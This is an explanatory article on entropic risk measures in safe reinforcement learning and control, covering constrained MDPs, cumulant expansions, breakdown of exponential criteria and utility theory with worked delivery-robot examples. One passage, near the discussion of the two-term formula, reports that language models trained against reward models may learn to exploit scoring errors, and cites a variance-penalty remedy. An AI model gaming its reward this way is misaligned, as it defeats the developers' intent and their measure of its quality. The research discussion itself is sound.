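# Entropic risk measures in safe reinforcement learning and constrained control

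## Background: safety costs, constraints and the entropic risk measure

The entropic risk measure turns a random cost into a single number that equals the average cost when the cost is certain and exceeds it otherwise. It has roots in decision theory and finance. Researchers in control engineering and reinforcement learning use it to steer automated systems away from rare but severe outcomes. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, from a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the system to avoid causing too much harm. Harm usually depends on chance, and the entropic risk measure is one way to measure it.

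### States, actions, rewards and costs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential choice. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. For a robot that carries parcels across a courtyard where people walk, the *state* is the robot's position and speed and the positions of the people around it. At each step the robot takes an *action*, such as braking or turning, and arrives in a new state. The new state is partly random, because a pedestrian may stop or a wheel may slip. The robot then receives a *reward*, say 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of what happens next do not depend on earlier events.

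A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use the whole past. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from one run of a policy. If runs have no natural end, modellers usually multiply the reward at step t by gamma^t, with a discount factor gamma between 0 and 1, to keep the sum finite. The return is random, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

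So far the model has no place for a collision. A designer could subtract points from the reward whenever the robot hits someone, but would then have to decide in advance how many deliveries a collision is worth. A constrained MDP keeps the two accounts apart. Each step produces a reward and also a safety cost, which might be 1 for entering a forbidden zone or a measure of the damage done. Write C for the total cost of a run. The problem is then:

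maximise E[return] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value and d is a limit that the designer sets. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace this framework to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman and describe it as the prevalent formalism in the field. The best policy may have to randomise. If a fast route has an expected cost of 20 and a slow one has an expected cost of 0, a robot that splits its runs evenly between them uses up an allowance of exactly 10, which neither route does alone.

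The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price on the cost. The price is the *Lagrange multiplier*, lambda, and the priced objective is

E[return] − lambda (E[C] − d).

For any fixed lambda this is an ordinary MDP again, in which the reward at each step is the old reward minus lambda times the cost. A learning algorithm can adjust lambda as it goes, raising it when the measured cost is above d and lowering it, though never below zero, when the cost is below d. A high final lambda means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost. Under suitable conditions, the problem with the best lambda has the same value as the constrained one, a property called *strong duality*. In finite problems with expected-cost limits, the expected reward and the expected cost are both linear in the frequencies with which a policy visits each state-action pair, so Kushwaha and colleagues can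 write the whole problem as a linear program.

### What a limit on expected cost leaves out

Suppose the robot has two policies. Policy A follows a gravel path round the edge of the courtyard, which wears down the tyres, so every run costs 10. Policy B cuts through the crowd. The robot hits someone with probability 0.1, at a cost of 100, and otherwise the cost is 0. The mean cost of policy B is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, the same as for policy A.

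If policy B is slightly faster, it earns slightly more reward and still meets the limit of d = 10 on expected cost. The constrained problem therefore selects B, which injures someone in one run out of ten. Changing lambda does not help, because every lambda penalizes both policies equally. Tightening the limit does not help either, because both policies fail at d = 9.

Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, call this insensitivity to everything except the mean a key limitation of what they term the risk-neutral paradigm. They argue that a system that interacts with people should operate safely in rare circumstances as well as on average. The traditional alternative in control engineering is to plan for the worst case. This distinguishes the two policies, since the worst cost is 10 for A and 100 for B. But worst-case planning requires trustworthy bounds on what the environment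 can do, and the resulting policy can be too cautious to use. In a crowded courtyard, for example, the worst case is a collision for almost any policy that moves the robot. Some safety requirements similarly set a limit that must hold at every step. Robot arms have torque limits of this kind, because exceeding them even once can ruin the hardware.

Risk-averse criteria lie between the average and the worst case. *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) considers a robot that must avoid colliding with pedestrians whose movements it can only forecast. The paper replaces the expected cost with the entropic risk measure because an expected value doesn't account for the shape of the distribution.

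### The definition

For a cost C and a risk parameter beta greater than 0, the entropic risk is

rho_beta(C) = (1/beta) log E[exp(beta C)]

where log is the natural logarithm. The calculation has three steps. First multiply each possible cost by beta and take the exponential, which stretches large costs far more than small ones. Then average the results, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Finally take the logarithm and divide by beta, which brings the answer back into units of cost.

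For policy A the steps cancel out. The exponential of 10 beta is the same in every run, so its average is the same number too, and the logarithm returns 10 whatever beta is. For policy B at beta = 0.01, the two possible costs become exp(0) = 1 and exp(1) ≈ 2.718. Their average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.718 ≈ 1.172, the logarithm of that is about 0.1586, and division by 0.01 gives 15.86. Larger values of beta push the figure up further:

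| beta | Entropic risk of policy A | Entropic risk of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 15.86 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 55.13 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 76.98 |

Policy A therefore meets a limit of 10 on the entropic risk at every positive beta, while policy B exceeds it. According to *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025), the entropic risk tends to the mean cost as beta goes to zero and to the worst possible cost as beta goes to infinity, and it increases strictly in between unless the cost is constant. For policy B, it rises from 10 towards 100. When beta is small, the entropic risk is close to the mean plus beta/2 times the variance.

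Only the product beta × C enters the exponential, so interpreting beta requires knowing the units of the cost. A team that switches from euros to cents must divide beta by 100 to keep the same attitude to risk. The average of exp(beta × C) must also be finite. A bounded cost guarantees this, but a cost with a sufficiently heavy tail can make the entropic risk infinite even when the mean cost is modest.

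Many papers work with a signal for which high values are good, such as a return or a distance from the nearest obstacle. For a signal S where high is safe, the mirrored form is

−(1/beta) log E[exp(−beta S)].

Setting S = −C turns this into −rho_beta(C), so the two forms are equivalent. This value is below the mean of S when S is uncertain, and a safety requirement becomes a lower bound instead of an upper bound. For policy B at beta = 0.01, the value is −15.86, while the mean of S is −10.

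### Sign conventions in the literature

Papers use different signs, letters and scales for the entropic risk measure, so a reader who moves between them can easily mistake a cautious policy for a reckless one. Wang and Chapman write the measure for costs as (−2/theta) log E[exp(−theta C/2)], so caution corresponds to a negative theta. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) and *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019), a study of robot learning, use the mirrored form on rewards with a positive parameter. *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP* (Ghosh and Moharrami, 2025) also uses a quantity that is better when higher, a "utility" whose entropic risk must stay above a threshold, but its risk-aversion parameter is negative.

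| Paper | Random quantity | Risk-averse when | Equivalent beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* | cost | theta > 0 | theta |
| *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* | cost | sigma > 0 | sigma |
| Wang and Chapman | cost | theta < 0 | −theta/2 |
| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | reward | gamma > 0 | gamma |
| Nass and colleagues | return | gamma > 0 | gamma |
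| Ghosh and Moharrami | utility | alpha < 0 | −alpha |

The letters clash as well. In the survey by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, gamma is the risk parameter and beta is the discount factor.

Verbal labels are less reliable than formulas. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) minimises the expected exponential of a positive parameter times the cost and describes this as risk-seeking, but this objective favours the risk-averse choice. With a parameter of 0.01, the expected exponential is about 1.105 for policy A and 1.172 for policy B, so minimising it selects A, the sure cost. Trying a paper's formula on a pair of policies like these is a quick way to tell which convention it follows.

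### Origins in operations research, control and finance

The measure's use in sequential decisions goes back to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They maximised the "certain equivalent" of the reward from an MDP, which is the sure amount that the decision-maker would value as much as the random reward. They assumed a constant sensitivity to risk, which leads to an exponential utility function. For processes of finite length they used value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. For processes without end they developed a policy iteration procedure, which starts with a fixed policy and improves it repeatedly until it reaches the best one. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit the paper with coining the name "risk-sensitive Markov decision process", and note that many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean applying the entropic measure.

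The idea reached control engineering a year later, when Jacobson (1973) studied linear systems whose cost is the exponential of a quadratic function in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*. In the ordinary quadratic problem with additive noise, the best controller is the same as it would be without noise, which is called the certainty equivalence principle. Jacobson found that under the exponential criterion the best controller was still linear but depended on the covariance of the noise, so the principle failed. He also showed that his controllers matched the solutions of two deterministic games, one cooperative and one noncooperative. Later researchers connected this work to robust control, in which engineers design controllers for worst-case disturbances.

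The name "entropic risk measure" comes from mathematical finance, where Föllmer and Schied treated the measure as an example of a *convex risk measure*. For costs, this means that a larger cost never has a smaller risk, that adding a fixed amount to the cost adds the same amount to the risk, and that the risk of a blend of two costs never exceeds the same blend of their separate risks. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020), which uses the measure as a constraint in an MDP, notes that it meets these conditions but lacks positive homogeneity, the property that doubling a cost doubles its risk. In Wang and Chapman's numerical example, a cost equals 1 with probability 0.2 and 2 with probability 0.8, and beta = 1. Twice the entropic risk of this cost is about 3.73, while the entropic risk of the doubled cost is about 3.81. Financial theorists reserve the term "coherent"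 for convex measures that also have this scaling property, so the entropic measure is not coherent.

The entropic risk measure has long been popular in engineering. Wang and Chapman, who call it exponential utility, found it to be the most common risk criterion in the literature on autonomous systems. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) reports that it is easier to compute with than a mean-variance criterion, but that practical applications have run into problems, including numerical ones caused by the exponential.

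### Which random quantity the measure applies to

The entropic risk measure applies to a random cost, and a sequential problem has several. One is the cost of a single step. In the experiments of *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), for example, the environment records a cost of 1 at each step that breaks a navigation or speed limit and 0 otherwise. Another random cost is the total over a whole run, which Ghosh and Moharrami constrain. The measure can also apply to the value of the next state, so that the risk-adjusted cost of a state equals its immediate cost plus the discounted entropic risk of the next state's value. Repeating this at every step gives a recursive, or nested, measure, as in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026).

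These choices can give different numbers for the same behaviour. Suppose the robot makes two crossings in a run, each crossing costs 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and beta is 0.1. Each crossing has an entropic risk of 1.59, and the two add up to 3.17. If the accidents are independent, the entropic risk of the whole run is also 3.17. But if both accidents have the same cause, such as a brake that fails either twice or not at all, the run costs 20 with probability 0.1, and its entropic risk is 4.94. The sum of step-by-step risks is the same in both cases, so it does not reflect how the faulty brake concentrates harm in a few bad runs.

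The choice also affects how hard planning is. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that with the recursive version, an optimal policy can use the same rule at every step. For the total discounted reward, they have to add information to the state before standard methods apply.

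## How the exponential becomes a mean plus a penalty on variance and higher moments

For small beta, the entropic risk measure is approximately the mean cost plus beta/2 times the variance, the first two terms of an infinite series. The remaining terms show how the measure responds to rare, severe costs, and the series' convergence conditions show how far one can rely on this approximation.

### The derivation

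Write m1, m2 and m3 for the averages of C, C^2 and C^3. The power series of the exponential gives

exp(beta C) = 1 + beta C + (beta^2/2) C^2 + (beta^3/6) C^3 + ...

Averaging both sides replaces each power of C by its mean:

E[exp(beta C)] = 1 + beta m1 + (beta^2/2) m2 + (beta^3/6) m3 + ...

The next step is the logarithm, whose series is log(1 + u) = u − u^2/2 + u^3/3 − ... Here u is everything after the 1 in the line above. Up to the third power of beta, its square and cube are

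u^2 = beta^2 m1^2 + beta^3 m1 m2 + ...

u^3 = beta^3 m1^3 + ...

Substituting these and collecting the terms with the same power of beta gives

log E[exp(beta C)] = beta m1 + (beta^2/2)(m2 − m1^2) + (beta^3/6)(m3 − 3 m1 m2 + 2 m1^3) + ...

The first bracket is the variance of C. The second is the average of (C − m1)^3, which measures asymmetry: it is positive when the cost has a long tail on the high side. Statisticians call these coefficients the *cumulants* of C and write the third as kappa_3. Dividing by beta gives

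rho_beta(C) = E[C] + (beta/2) Var(C) + (beta^2/6) kappa_3 + (beta^3/24) kappa_4 + ...

The fourth cumulant, kappa_4, is the average of (C − m1)^4 minus three times the squared variance.

The single parameter beta therefore fixes the weight of every cumulant. Control engineers have also worked with the cumulants directly. In *Linear Cumulant Control and Its Relationship to Risk-Sensitive Control*, Mou, Liberty and colleagues derive equations for the cumulants of a quadratic control cost from the function log E[exp(beta C)], and relate control based on the first k cumulants to the exponential criterion.

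Papers on reinforcement learning usually stop at the variance and write the remaining terms as O(beta^2). Granados and Pacheco (2026), for example, do this in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* and credit the expansion to Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002). The notation means that, for a fixed distribution of costs, the error shrinks at least as fast as beta^2 as beta goes to zero. It doesn't give the size of the error at the beta used in practice. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) accordingly states the expansion for small beta.

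Some proofs need only the small-beta behaviour. In *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023) show that if the mean of a non-negative cost is below a threshold, the entropic risk is also below it for some positive beta. They expand only the exponential and use the fact that log(1 + u) is less than u for positive u. This bounds the entropic risk above by m1 + (beta/2) m2 + ..., which approaches the mean as beta shrinks. The bound is looser than the full expansion because it contains the raw second moment m2 instead of the variance. For policy B, the robot that cuts through the crowd, the bound is 17.18 at beta = 0.01, while the entropic risk is 15.86.

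### When high values are safe

For a signal S where high is good, substituting S = −C gives

−(1/beta) log E[exp(−beta S)] = E[S] − (beta/2) Var(S) + (beta^2/6) kappa_3(S) − (beta^3/24) kappa_4(S) + ...

To second order this is the expected safety minus beta/2 times the variance. The third term keeps its plus sign because reversing a signal also reverses its asymmetry, and with it the sign of kappa_3. Policy B has rare, very high costs, so kappa_3 is 72,000 for its cost and −72,000 for its safety signal. At beta = 0.01 the third term therefore adds 1.2 to the risk and subtracts 1.2 from the safety value. If a safety signal instead has rare, very high values, its kappa_3 is positive and the third term raises the safety value.

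The asymmetry of a cost distribution can matter more than its variance. Suppose the robot can leave the building by two gates. The north gate costs 90 in nine runs out of ten and 190 in the tenth. The south gate costs 111 in nine runs out of ten and 1 in the tenth. Both average 100, but the south gate has the higher variance, 1,089 against 900. At beta = 0.001, the north gate's lower variance gives it the lower entropic risk, about 100.46 against 100.53. At beta = 0.01, the south gate has the lower risk, 104.10 against 105.86. The preference switches at a beta of about 0.0034, because the north gate's bad runs are much worse than its average and the south gate's are only slightly worse.

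Reversing the signal without also reversing the sign in the exponent produces a different problem. *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) notes that minimising a cost and maximising the corresponding reward are the same task under an average criterion but not under an exponential one. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the risk-averse and risk-seeking formulas for one signal differ only in the sign of their even-cumulant terms. For policy B at beta = 0.01, the risk-averse value of S is −10 − 4.5 − 1.2 − ... = −15.86, and the risk-seeking value is −10 + 4.5 − 1.2 + ... = −6.53.

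The weight on the variance also depends on the base of the exponential. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) allows any base b above 1, partly because algebraic number theory can be applied to the computation when the base is rational. Its risk factor gamma corresponds to beta = gamma × log b, so the weight on the variance is about 0.35 gamma with base 2, compared with 0.5 gamma with base e.

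### Normal costs

If C has a normal distribution with mean mu and variance sigma^2, the series stops after two terms. To see why, multiply the normal density by exp(beta c). The exponent becomes

−(c − mu)^2/(2 sigma^2) + beta c = −(c − mu − beta sigma^2)^2/(2 sigma^2) + beta mu + beta^2 sigma^2/2.

The first term on the right belongs to another normal density, with the same variance and its centre moved up by beta sigma^2. That density integrates to 1, which leaves E[exp(beta C)] = exp(beta mu + beta^2 sigma^2/2). Hence

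rho_beta(C) = mu + beta sigma^2/2

for every beta, large or small.

In this case, choosing beta is the same as choosing how heavily to penalise variance. *The Relative Entropy of Expectation and Price* (2025), a work on finance, treats the corresponding parameter in mean-variance optimisation as the Lagrange multiplier of a constraint on variance. It presents the entropic criterion as the extension of mean-variance optimisation that adds the higher moments.

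A portfolio experiment by Nass and colleagues is an example of the normal case. They simulated 30 assets with independent normal returns, whose means rose from 0.5 to 4 as their standard deviations rose from 0.01 to 2. The return of any fixed portfolio is then normal, and its entropic value is exactly the mean minus beta/2 times the variance. At beta = 1, holding only the riskiest asset has a value of 4 − 2 = 2, compared with about 0.5 for the safest. At beta = 5, the riskiest asset's value falls to 4 − 10 = −6. As beta rose from 0.1 to 10, the learned portfolios likewise had narrower returns and lower means. This is good evidence that the learning algorithm optimises its objective, but it provides little evidence about asymmetric risks, since a fixed portfolio in this market has none.

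### Policy B and the limits of the series

Policy B's cost, 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, has a variance of 900, a kappa_3 of 72,000 and a kappa_4 of 4,140,000. Adding one term at a time gives these partial sums:

| Last term included | beta = 0.01 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 14.5 | 55 |
| Third cumulant | 15.7 | 175 |
| Fourth cumulant | 15.87 | 347.5 |
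| Fifth cumulant | 15.87 | 299.5 |
| Sixth cumulant | 15.86 | −610.5 |
| Exact entropic risk | 15.86 | 76.98 |

At beta = 0.01, the sum of the first three terms is within 0.2 of the exact value. At beta = 0.1, the partial sums swing more and more widely as terms are added. The third partial sum exceeds 100, the highest possible cost, and the sixth is negative, even though the cost can't be.

The logarithm causes this. A power series in beta converges only for values closer to zero than the nearest point, real or complex, where the function is singular. Here the logarithm is singular where its argument is zero, so 0.9 + 0.1 exp(100 beta) = 0, or exp(100 beta) = −9. No real beta solves this equation, but a complex one does, with 100 beta = log 9 + i pi. The distance of 100 beta from zero is then the square root of 2.197^2 + 3.142^2, or about 3.83, so the series for policy B converges only for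 beta within about 0.038 of zero. The measure itself is defined at every real beta, because the average of exp(beta C) is always positive and finite there.

A similar argument covers any bounded cost. If the lowest and highest possible costs differ by R, the series converges whenever beta × R is less than pi. For policy B this guarantees convergence for beta up to 0.031, slightly short of the true limit. The first two terms can still be inaccurate when the series converges. At beta = 0.02, well inside the limit, they give 19, while the entropic risk is 24.70.

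The two-term formula can err in either direction. For policy B it is too low until beta reaches about 0.17 and too high after that. Above beta = 0.2 it exceeds 100, the cost of the worst run, which the entropic risk never does. Hahami and colleagues describe the same problem in the training of language models. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a separate reward model scores highly, and the language model may learn to exploit errors in the scores. One remedy is to score each answer with several reward models and subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. Hahami and colleagues show that this is the entropic formula for normally distributed scores. In their example, eight of ten reward models give an answer a high score and two flag it as bad. With strong risk aversion, the mean-minus-variance rule assigns the answer a value below the lowest of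 the ten scores. They still recommend the rule as a default for small groups of reward models, because a few scores give poor estimates of the higher cumulants.

### When the exponential average is infinite

If the cost is unbounded, the average of its exponential is finite only if the probability of large costs shrinks fast enough to offset the exponential's growth.

A squared error is a common example in control. Let C = X^2, where X is normal with mean 0 and variance sigma^2. X could be the robot's distance from the centre of its lane. Multiplying the density of X by exp(beta x^2) gives a function proportional to

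exp(−x^2 (1 − 2 beta sigma^2)/(2 sigma^2)).

If 2 beta sigma^2 is less than 1, this is still a bell curve, only wider, and the integral gives E[exp(beta C)] = 1/sqrt(1 − 2 beta sigma^2). The entropic risk is then

rho_beta(C) = −(1/(2 beta)) log(1 − 2 beta sigma^2).

If 2 beta sigma^2 is 1 or more, the curve no longer falls away on either side, so the integral is infinite. The entropic risk is therefore finite only for beta below 1/(2 sigma^2). With sigma = 1, it is 1.12 at beta = 0.1, 2.01 at 0.4, 3.99 at 0.49, 6.23 at 0.499, and infinite from 0.5 on. C has mean 1 and variance 2, so the two-term formula gives only 1.5 at beta = 0.5, where the true value is infinite.

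How fast the tail falls decides which of these things happens. The next table compares three costs that all have mean 10 and variance 900. The first is normal. The second has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides. The third is policy B. (The first two can go below zero, which few real safety costs do.)

| beta | Normal | Laplace | Policy B |
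|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.5 | 14.60 | 15.86 |
| 0.04 | 28 | 41.82 | 46.25 |
| 0.05 | 32.5 | infinite | 55.13 |
| 0.1 | 55 | infinite | 76.98 |
| 0.5 | 235 | infinite | 95.39 |

A limit on the mean and the variance would treat the three alike.

With still heavier tails, the entropic risk is infinite for every positive beta. Suppose the probability that the cost exceeds x is 1/x^3 for every x above 1. The mean is 1.5 and the variance 0.75, but the exponential grows faster than any power of x, so its expectation is infinite. The entropic risk of a lognormal cost, the exponential of a normal variable, is also infinite for every positive beta, even though its cumulants of every order are finite.

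An engineer could cap the recorded cost, but the cap would then largely determine the entropic risk. At beta = 1, capping the power-law cost at 100 gives an entropic risk between 86 and 100, while capping it at 1,000 gives one between 979 and 1,000. The mean is about 1.5 in both cases. When the tails are truly heavy, Hahami and colleagues suggest using a criterion based on quantiles instead, such as the average cost over a fixed worst fraction of outcomes.

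### Breakdown in linear-exponential-quadratic control

The squared normal variable is a simple version of the problem Jacobson studied, which engineers call linear-exponential-quadratic control. The noise is normal, and the cost grows like the square of the noise when the noise is large, so the expected exponential can be infinite. In *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, Moehle (2021) uses the term *neurotic breakdown* for when the best achievable risk is finite at one value of the risk parameter and infinite at a larger one. At the larger value, the criterion cannot rank controllers because they all have infinite risk.

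Whittle (1981) generalised Jacobson's work and showed that modified versions of the classical results survive under the exponential criterion, including the certainty equivalence principle. As Moehle explains it, Whittle's principle turns the stochastic problem into a game without chance. The planner chooses the controls, and an opponent called "nature" chooses the noise to make the cost high, but pays a price for implausible noise. The price falls as beta rises. For the squared error above, nature picks x to maximise

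x^2 − x^2/(2 beta sigma^2).

If beta is below 1/(2 sigma^2), the penalty exceeds the gain and nature's best choice is x = 0. If beta is above it, nature can increase its net gain without limit by making x larger. The game therefore has the same threshold as the integral.

*On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) states that, in problems with many dimensions, the exponential objective is undefined if 1/(beta sigma^2) is smaller than the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines the curvature of the cost with how noise feeds through the system. If 1/(beta sigma^2) is larger, dynamic programming solves the problem exactly. Beta must therefore be small if the system amplifies noise strongly or the cost is sharply curved.

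Longer runs also lower the threshold. If nobody corrects the robot's position and each step adds independent noise with variance s^2, its squared error after T steps has a finite entropic risk only for beta below 1/(2 T s^2). Feedback control reduces the accumulated error but does not always remove the limit. In a one-dimensional example in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012), with a quadratic cost at the final time only, for some risk parameters the solution exists only for runs up to a certain length. At that length, the formula gives an infinite control.

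An exponential controller can require extra control effort even before its parameter reaches the breakdown point. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) compares this controller in simulation with one derived from an explicit constraint on risk. The two behaved similarly for exponential parameters below 0.006. At 0.006, the exponential controller needed more control effort to keep the state penalties about as low as the other did. The paper reports that the risk-constrained controller was well behaved at every setting tried, whereas the exponential one has a breakdown point that a designer must stay away from. The comparison covers only one simulated system and was made by the inventors of the risk-constrained method, but the breakdown point itself follows from the mathematics.

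### From the expansion to a learned policy

For a fixed distribution of costs, the expansion is a mathematical identity that holds for any policy in any environment, wherever the series converges. But changing beta usually changes the policy and therefore the distribution.

*Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) uses the two-term expansion to argue that beta gives explicit control over the trade-off between expected return and risk. If risk means variance, this is true for normal returns, where a higher beta never leads to an optimal policy with a higher variance, but it isn't true in general. In the example of the two gates, raising beta from 0.001 to 0.01 moves the robot to the gate with the higher variance. The paper's derivation also approximates E[exp(beta X)] by exp(beta E[X]) for beta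 near zero. Taking logarithms turns that approximation into the plain mean, so a step that relies on it drops the variance term. Experiments are therefore still needed to determine how cautious the resulting agent is.

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021) deliberately use the two-term formula in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, which studies agents that must move between tasks that differ only in their rewards. They describe each reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. Once the agent has learned the mean and covariance of the accumulated features under a policy, it can calculate the mean and variance of the return for any new set of weights without further trials. The full exponential would require the whole distribution, and when they tried to compute it, they ran into numbers too large or too small for the computer to store. The standard remedy,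 which factors out the largest exponent before summing, helped relatively little. They report that the two-term version approximated the exact criterion very well for various values of beta. They tested this on navigation and robot-arm tasks, and it may not hold where accidents are rarer and more severe, as the result for policy B at beta = 0.1 shows.

Even a finite exponential average can be too extreme to learn from. Granados and Pacheco trained a network to predict the exponential of the return in CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. With risk-averse settings, the network's predictions and gradients were almost zero, and learning became unstable.

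## What attitude to risk the measure expresses

The entropic risk of an uncertain cost is the certain cost that a decision-maker with exponential utility would consider just as bad, and beta measures how strongly they dislike uncertainty. Entropic risk can also describe a decision-maker who cares only about the average cost but doubts the probabilities used to calculate it.

### Exponential utility

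Expected utility theory ranks gambles by the average of u(x), where x is the outcome (high is good) and u is a utility function. If u is concave, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, and the decision-maker is risk-averse. The exponential utility function is

u(x) = −exp(−beta x).

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot has wealth w and pays the cost C of a run. The expected utility is −exp(−beta w) E[exp(beta C)]. Paying a sure cost c instead gives a utility of −exp(−beta w) exp(beta c). The two are equal when exp(beta c) = E[exp(beta C)], so c is rho_beta(C). Economists call c the *certainty equivalent* of the gamble. With beta = 0.01, the operator would pay up to 15.86 per run to avoid policy B's 10% chance of losing 100. This is the average loss of 10 plus a risk premium of 5.86.

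Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related such premiums to a local measure of risk aversion. The measure now carries his name and Kenneth Arrow's:

A(x) = −u''(x)/u'(x).

For a small gamble, the premium is about A(x)/2 times the variance. The exponential utility has first derivative beta exp(−beta x) and second derivative −beta^2 exp(−beta x), so A(x) equals beta at every x. The premium is therefore about beta/2 times the variance, which matches the variance term in the power series.

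### Constant absolute risk aversion

A(x) doesn't depend on x, a property economists call constant absolute risk aversion, so the operator's wealth w cancelled out of the calculation above. If every run also incurs an unavoidable cost of 50 for recharging the battery, the entropic risk of each policy rises by exactly 50 and the ranking of the policies stays the same.

Other utility functions lack this property. For example, an operator who minimises the average squared cost has a certainty equivalent of the square root of E[C^2]. This is 31.6 for policy B, so the operator prefers a sure cost of 20. Adding the recharging cost to both options raises policy B's certainty equivalent to 67.1 and the sure cost to 70. The operator then switches to policy B, even though the recharging cost doesn't affect the risk to pedestrians.

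Only exponential utility has a constant positive A(x), as *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) states in its review of the theory. Since −u''/u' is minus the slope of log u', if it equals beta everywhere, log u' is a straight line and u' is proportional to exp(−beta x). In *Convex Risk Measures*, a survey of the financial theory, Föllmer and Knispel cite a related result by Bruno de Finetti that if adding a sure cost always raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount, the utility function must be exponential or, in the limiting case, linear.

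This constancy is also the main reason many economists consider exponential utility unrealistic, according to *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* (2017). A millionaire can usually tolerate a bet of 1,000 euros better than a student. The objection matters less for a robot, whose operator may well want the same caution on every run, but it matters more if harm accumulates. With undiscounted costs and a fixed beta, a robot that has already injured someone makes the same choices for the rest of the run as one that hasn't, if they are otherwise in the same state. If the operator would lose its licence after a second injury, the designer has to include that loss in the cost, because the exponential alone will not make the robot more careful after the first injury.

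### Between the mean and the worst case

The power series shows why the entropic risk tends to the mean as beta tends to zero: all the later terms vanish. For the worst-case limit, let M be the highest possible cost and p its probability. Then E[exp(beta C)] lies between p exp(beta M) and exp(beta M). Taking logarithms and dividing by beta gives

M − log(1/p)/beta ≤ rho_beta(C) ≤ M,

so the entropic risk tends to M as beta grows. For policy B, log(1/p) is 2.303. At beta = 0.5 the lower bound is 95.39, which is also the exact value to two decimals.

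Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, use Jensen's inequality to prove that the entropic risk of a cost C, (1/beta) log E[exp(beta C)], never decreases as beta increases from zero. If beta_2 > beta_1 > 0, then E[exp(beta_2 C)] is at least E[exp(beta_1 C)] raised to the power beta_2/beta_1. Taking logarithms and dividing by beta_2 gives the result.

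The lower bound also shows how large beta must be before a very rare disaster noticeably raises the entropic risk. Suppose an accident costs 100 and has a probability of one in a million, so log(1/p) is 13.8. At beta = 0.01, the entropic risk is 0.00017, close to the mean of 0.0001. It reaches 50 only when beta is about 0.28. A designer worried about one-in-a-million events therefore needs a beta so large that policy B would look almost as bad as a certain collision.

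### Convex but not coherent

The properties that make the measure convex but not coherent follow directly from its formula:

- It is monotone. If C never exceeds D, then exp(beta C) never exceeds exp(beta D), so C has no higher risk than D.
- It is translation-invariant. Adding a sure cost k multiplies the average exponential by exp(beta k), which adds k to the risk.
- It is convex. For t between 0 and 1, Hölder's inequality bounds E[exp(beta(tC + (1 − t)D))] by E[exp(beta C)]^t times E[exp(beta D)]^(1 − t). Taking logarithms shows that the blend's risk is at most the blend of the two risks.
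- It is not positively homogeneous, because rho_beta(2C) = 2 rho_{2 beta}(C). For policy B at beta = 0.01, doubling the cost raises the risk from 15.86 to 49.40, more than three times as much.

Because the entropic risk measure is convex, spreading a risk out can lower its value. If two robots each carry half the load through the crowd, and each has an independent 10% chance of an accident costing 50, the entropic risk at beta = 0.01 is 12.57, compared with 15.86 for one robot carrying the whole load. Convexity doesn't apply to tossing a coin before each run to choose between policies A and B, because the toss averages the exponentials of the costs, not the costs themselves. The resulting risk is 12.97, slightly above 12.93, the average of the two policies' risks.

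According to *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017), linear and exponential utility functions are the only ones defined for all real outcomes whose certainty equivalents have this convexity property. Coherence also requires positive homogeneity. The entropic measure belongs to the family of optimized certainty equivalents, and *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* (2025) cites a theorem that members of this family are coherent exactly when they have a suitable piecewise linear utility.

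Whether the lack of homogeneity is a flaw depends on the harm. For example, two broken legs may well be more than twice as bad for an operator as one. Because the measure is not homogeneous, a designer who changes the units of cost must also rescale beta and any limit on the entropic risk.

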